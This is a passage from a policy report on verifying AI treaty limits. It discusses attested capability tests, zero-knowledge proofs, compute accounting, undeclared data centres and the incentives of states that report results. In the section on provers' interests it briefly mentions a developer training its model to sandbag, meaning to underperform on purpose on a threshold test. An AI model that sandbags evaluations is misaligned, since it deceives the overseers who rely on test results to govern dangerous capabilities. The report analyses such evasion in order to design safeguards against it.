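A treaty could require a supervised trial when a model passes the written test, and a halt only if the trial's result is positive. This would avoid halting over exam skill alone, but State A could keep training during the trial and might replace the tested model with a stronger one before the trial ended. If passing the written test triggered the halt directly, the states would risk stopping too early. They would have to choose between these risks when they wrote the treaty, because an attestation can show only that the model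 reached the score they chose.

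## What a sceptical state can conclude from an attestation

After an attested test, State B holds a yes-or-no verdict, the commitments to the weights and the test, and either a zero-knowledge proof or a signed report. It can check some of this evidence itself but has to rely on someone else for the rest. None of it shows whether State A has a stronger model than the one it submitted.

### What State B can check alone

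State B depends least on others if the verdict comes with a zero-knowledge proof. It can check the proof on an ordinary processor in its own capital, using a verifier its own engineers wrote. It can also recompute ρ from the two states' random numbers and confirm that the proof refers to the published commitments and the agreed threshold.

With an enclave report, State B also has to accept the chip maker's key and believe nobody tampered with the machine. In a jointly controlled room, it relies on its own computer and guards.

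Whichever method State B uses, it still needs experts to judge whether the test measures the danger. Baker and colleagues likewise note that treaty rules in general need a separate analysis to show that they address the risk.

| What State B wants to know | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave report | Jointly controlled room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the committed model earn this verdict? | Checks alone | Relies on the chip maker and the machine's physical security | Checks with its own machine and guards |
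| Does the test measure the danger? | Relies on experts | Relies on experts | Relies on experts |
| Is this State A's strongest model? | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

### Whether State A submitted the right model

A treaty that halts training at a threshold is concerned with all of a state's models. To show that it has not crossed, State A would have to establish that

*C*(*W*) < τ for every model *W* that State A holds

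An attestation covers one *W*, which State A chose. State A could submit an early saved version of its newest model, or test a weak model and deploy a stronger one. It could also train a second model and never declare it.

These tricks don't undermine a crossing claim, because one model above the threshold is enough. Even the model's origin makes little difference. If State A stole the weights from State B, State B might resent having to halt because of its own model, but a model with that capability would still exist.

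Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into four tasks: confirming that declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed, that the declared evaluation results are genuine, that known data centres have accounted for all their work, and that no data centres are hidden. An attested capability test completes only the second task. Cankaya and colleagues designed a network gateway to help with two others, checking where declared models came from and accounting for the work of known data centres.

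### Linking the test to deployment and training

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes checking that the weights in the evaluation enclave match those in deployment or training. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of that report (March 2026), this could catch an attempt to submit a weaker model for testing.

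The link to deployment is easier to build. State B can use State A's public service like any other customer and challenge replies at random, as in the scheme by South and colleagues. If a different model wrote 2% of the replies, State B would have about a 95% chance of detecting at least one of them with 150 challenges. But State B can't send challenges to a model that only the developer's researchers or the defence ministry use. For such models, Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the data centre so that the weights cannot leave, and monitoring it closely.

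To link the test to training, State A could publish a hash of the weights at regular intervals during a declared run. The last hash would have to match C_W. The states could then pick random stretches of the run and repeat them in a closed room, to confirm that each saved version leads to the next. If the run had 1,000 stretches and State A had invented 100 of them, repeating 30 would expose at least one invented stretch about 96% of the time. But if State A had invented only one, it would go undetected 97% of the time. State A might also design its code and data to defeat a partial repeat, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an open research problem.

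With this link in place, State A can't pass off last year's model as the result of this year's run. It could still copy the weights halfway through and train the copy somewhere else. The record of the declared run would be accurate but would not include the stronger copy.

*Compute accounting* is meant to close this gap. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the two sides work out whether enough chip time is unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. For example, 100,000 chips supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If State A accounts for 98% of them, 4.3 million are left. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, too few for the largest training runs but ample for fine-tuning a copy of a strong model. To rule out such fine-tuning, the treaty would need to limit unexplained chip time much more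 tightly than a rule against large training runs would require.

### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge *proof of training* would show that a committed model came from running a stated training procedure on committed data, without anyone having to repeat the run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how far such proofs are from the scale of a frontier model. Early practical versions handled simple models such as logistic regression. A later system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

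Proving a training run is difficult because each step includes a forward pass through the model, a backward pass to work out how the weights should change, and the change itself. Even if someone could prove all this with an overhead of 50 times, similar to Sable's for running a model, the proof for a three-month training run would keep 50 clusters of the same size busy for three months.

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor picks some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. Proving the main operations on 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. The method can also show that a model does better on the chosen text than an earlier committed version.

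This shows the same thing as the perplexity test described earlier, although Liang and colleagues call it a proof of training. State B would learn how well one file predicts some text, but not how State A made the file or what else it trained. For now, linking the file to a training run requires repeating stretches of the training and checking records of chip use.

### Models that nobody declared

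Records from known data centres are no help if State A has an unknown one. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts powers roughly 10,000 H100s. In 100 days, that many chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat more than outside estimates for training GPT-4. Running a stolen or copied model takes far fewer chips than training one.

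Public records also leave the location or owner of many chips unknown. The research group Epoch AI located the data centres that house 15% of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. An intelligence agency could presumably do better, but it would be searching for sites that their owners were trying to hide.

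New chips are easier to track. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If the states tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips made before the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models take less computation to build. They consider only technical feasibility, and legal and political obstacles would add to the difficulty.

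Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews may reveal what satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective, and both have precedents. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because results depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A team that secretly fine-tunes a copied model could be much smaller than one that builds a data centre.

If State B thinks there is a 10% chance that State A has an undeclared model above the threshold, a flawless attestation that a different model did not cross the threshold should not change that estimate. Only evidence about State A's chips, staff and other models can change it.

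### Which reports go against the prover's interest

State B should also consider what State A gains from the verdict. Suppose State B initially thinks there is a 30% chance that State A's model has crossed the threshold, and that State A would report a real crossing 60% of the time. If a halt would hurt State A, it might falsely report a crossing only 2% of the time when there was none, so even an unsupported report makes State B 93% sure. If State A wants a halt and would do so 30% of the time, the same report makes State B only 46% sure. An attestation that stopped 95% of those false reports would raise that to about 94%. Attestation is therefore most useful when the prover benefits from the claim it makes.

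*A developer that wants to avoid a halt* benefits from a low score. It can submit a weaker model, train its model to sandbag, or delay the test until it has finished training its next model. Its government may repeat the result without knowing that the company cheated. To prevent delays, the treaty could require tests on fixed dates or after a set amount of training. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

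If the same developer admits a crossing, it is acting against its interest, so State B has good reason to believe the admission. This does not hold if the developer doubts the halt will happen, because a high score also attracts customers and investors.

*A trailing state that wants a halt* benefits from a high score. If everyone must stop once any party crosses the threshold, that state could halt the leader's development by faking a single pass, so the precautions against leaked questions and narrow training matter most in this case.

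A trailing state may not want a halt. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to encourage a mutual agreement. If China expected a halt to keep it in second place, it would have a motive to deny that its model had crossed the threshold, so an admission would be credible.

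A leading state may benefit from reporting its own crossing, even though it has to stop too, because it keeps the model it has already built and the halt may prevent rivals from catching up. The treaty could make such a report more credible by also restricting how the leader uses that model, but the leader would then have more reason to keep quiet. It might also keep quiet because it doubts that others would stop. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President Vance saying he was unsure about a pause because China might not pause if America did. State B therefore can't treat a leader's silence as evidence that the leader's model is below the threshold.

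| Prover | Claim that serves its interest | Claim against its interest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that wants no halt | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Trailing state that wants to stop the leader | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Trailing state that expects to catch up | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Leading state that wants to preserve its lead | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Leading state that fears others will not stop | Not crossed | Crossed |

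If a prover makes a claim against its own interest, State B has a reason to believe the prover is honest. An honest prover can still be wrong, though, especially when it claims that a model has not crossed the threshold.

### Who holds and contests the secret test

Whoever writes the test also has an interest in the result. State B may write questions that are too hard if it wants to keep training, or too easy if it wants to stop State A. State A has the opposite temptation in each case. Both states could contribute questions, and a model would count as crossing the threshold only if it did well on each state's share.

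Requiring a model to pass separately on each state's questions protects both sides from a test that is too easy, but it takes more questions. A model with a true pass rate of 57.5% has a 91% chance of reaching 217 passes on a single 400-question test. If it has to show that its true pass rate is above 50% on each state's questions separately, with 200 questions from each, it needs 112 passes on each set, and its chance of success falls to about 48%. Getting back to 91% would take about 500 questions from each state.

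The two-part rule also lets either state use unanswerable questions to block a finding that the model crossed the threshold. Each state therefore needs a right to contest the other's questions after the sample inspection and trial runs but before the verdict. If objections were allowed after the verdict, the losing side would always find something wrong with the test.

The states can share control of the finished question bank by encrypting it and splitting the key between them so that neither can decrypt it alone. This stops either state from secretly giving the whole bank to its developers, although each still knows the questions it wrote.

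A neutral institute could write and hold the test instead. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of a Tsinghua University centre, favours replicable tests and third-party involvement. A secret test can still be replicable, because C_T fixes the questions and another team can repeat the run in a closed room. But an institute that held weapons questions would become a target for spies, and both states would have to trust its staff. For the most dangerous subjects, two weapons laboratories that already have the relevant knowledge may be safer authors than a new international body.

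### What the main reports conclude

The main reports on verification agree that today's secure chips are a weak basis for a deal between rivals. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of enclave-based evaluation to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. MIRI repeated the warning in 2026. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that confidential computing can already support such evaluations but is unlikely to be secure against all state-level attacks.

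An article in Lawfare is more optimistic, arguing that confidential computing is probably enough to start with and that companies and safety institutes could already use the OpenMined pilot's approach at scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative helps reconcile these views by distinguishing between levels of sensitivity. It considers today's hardware usable on a limited scale for low-sensitivity work, but expects extremely sensitive work to need serious investment in data-centre security. A weapons test on a state's best model is clearly extremely sensitive work.

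The reports differ more on how soon better systems could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That forecast already assumes algorithms improve quickly and developers can spread training over many small sites. It depends on new monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. The experts behind the UN brief disagree widely about hardware that could satisfy rival states. The most optimistic estimate that it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it can't be done.

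Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. An early treaty would therefore depend heavily on inspectors, and State A would have to grant more access than it would if the tools were mature.

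Better hardware would not solve the problem of what to test. Scher and Thiergart list developing effective evaluations as a separate difficulty from securing the test and identifying the model. MIRI judged that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them in 2026, though evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed development. These reports therefore give State B more reason to expect, within a few years, a trustworthy test machine than a test that can rule out a dangerous capability.

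State B also has to decide how much doubt it can accept. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear arms control to argue that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. That advice suits a threshold where a small violation does little harm, but it is harder to follow if one hidden model could give a rival a decisive advantage.

Both states also need to trust the people who develop the tools. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers consider how the two countries could do this research in a way both trust. They describe approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary, and call for more testing because some methods are more mature than others.

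Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi also called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the new US-China dialogue is meant to share testing methods and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither the AsiaOne nor the Xinhua account of the meeting mentions verification of AI capabilities.
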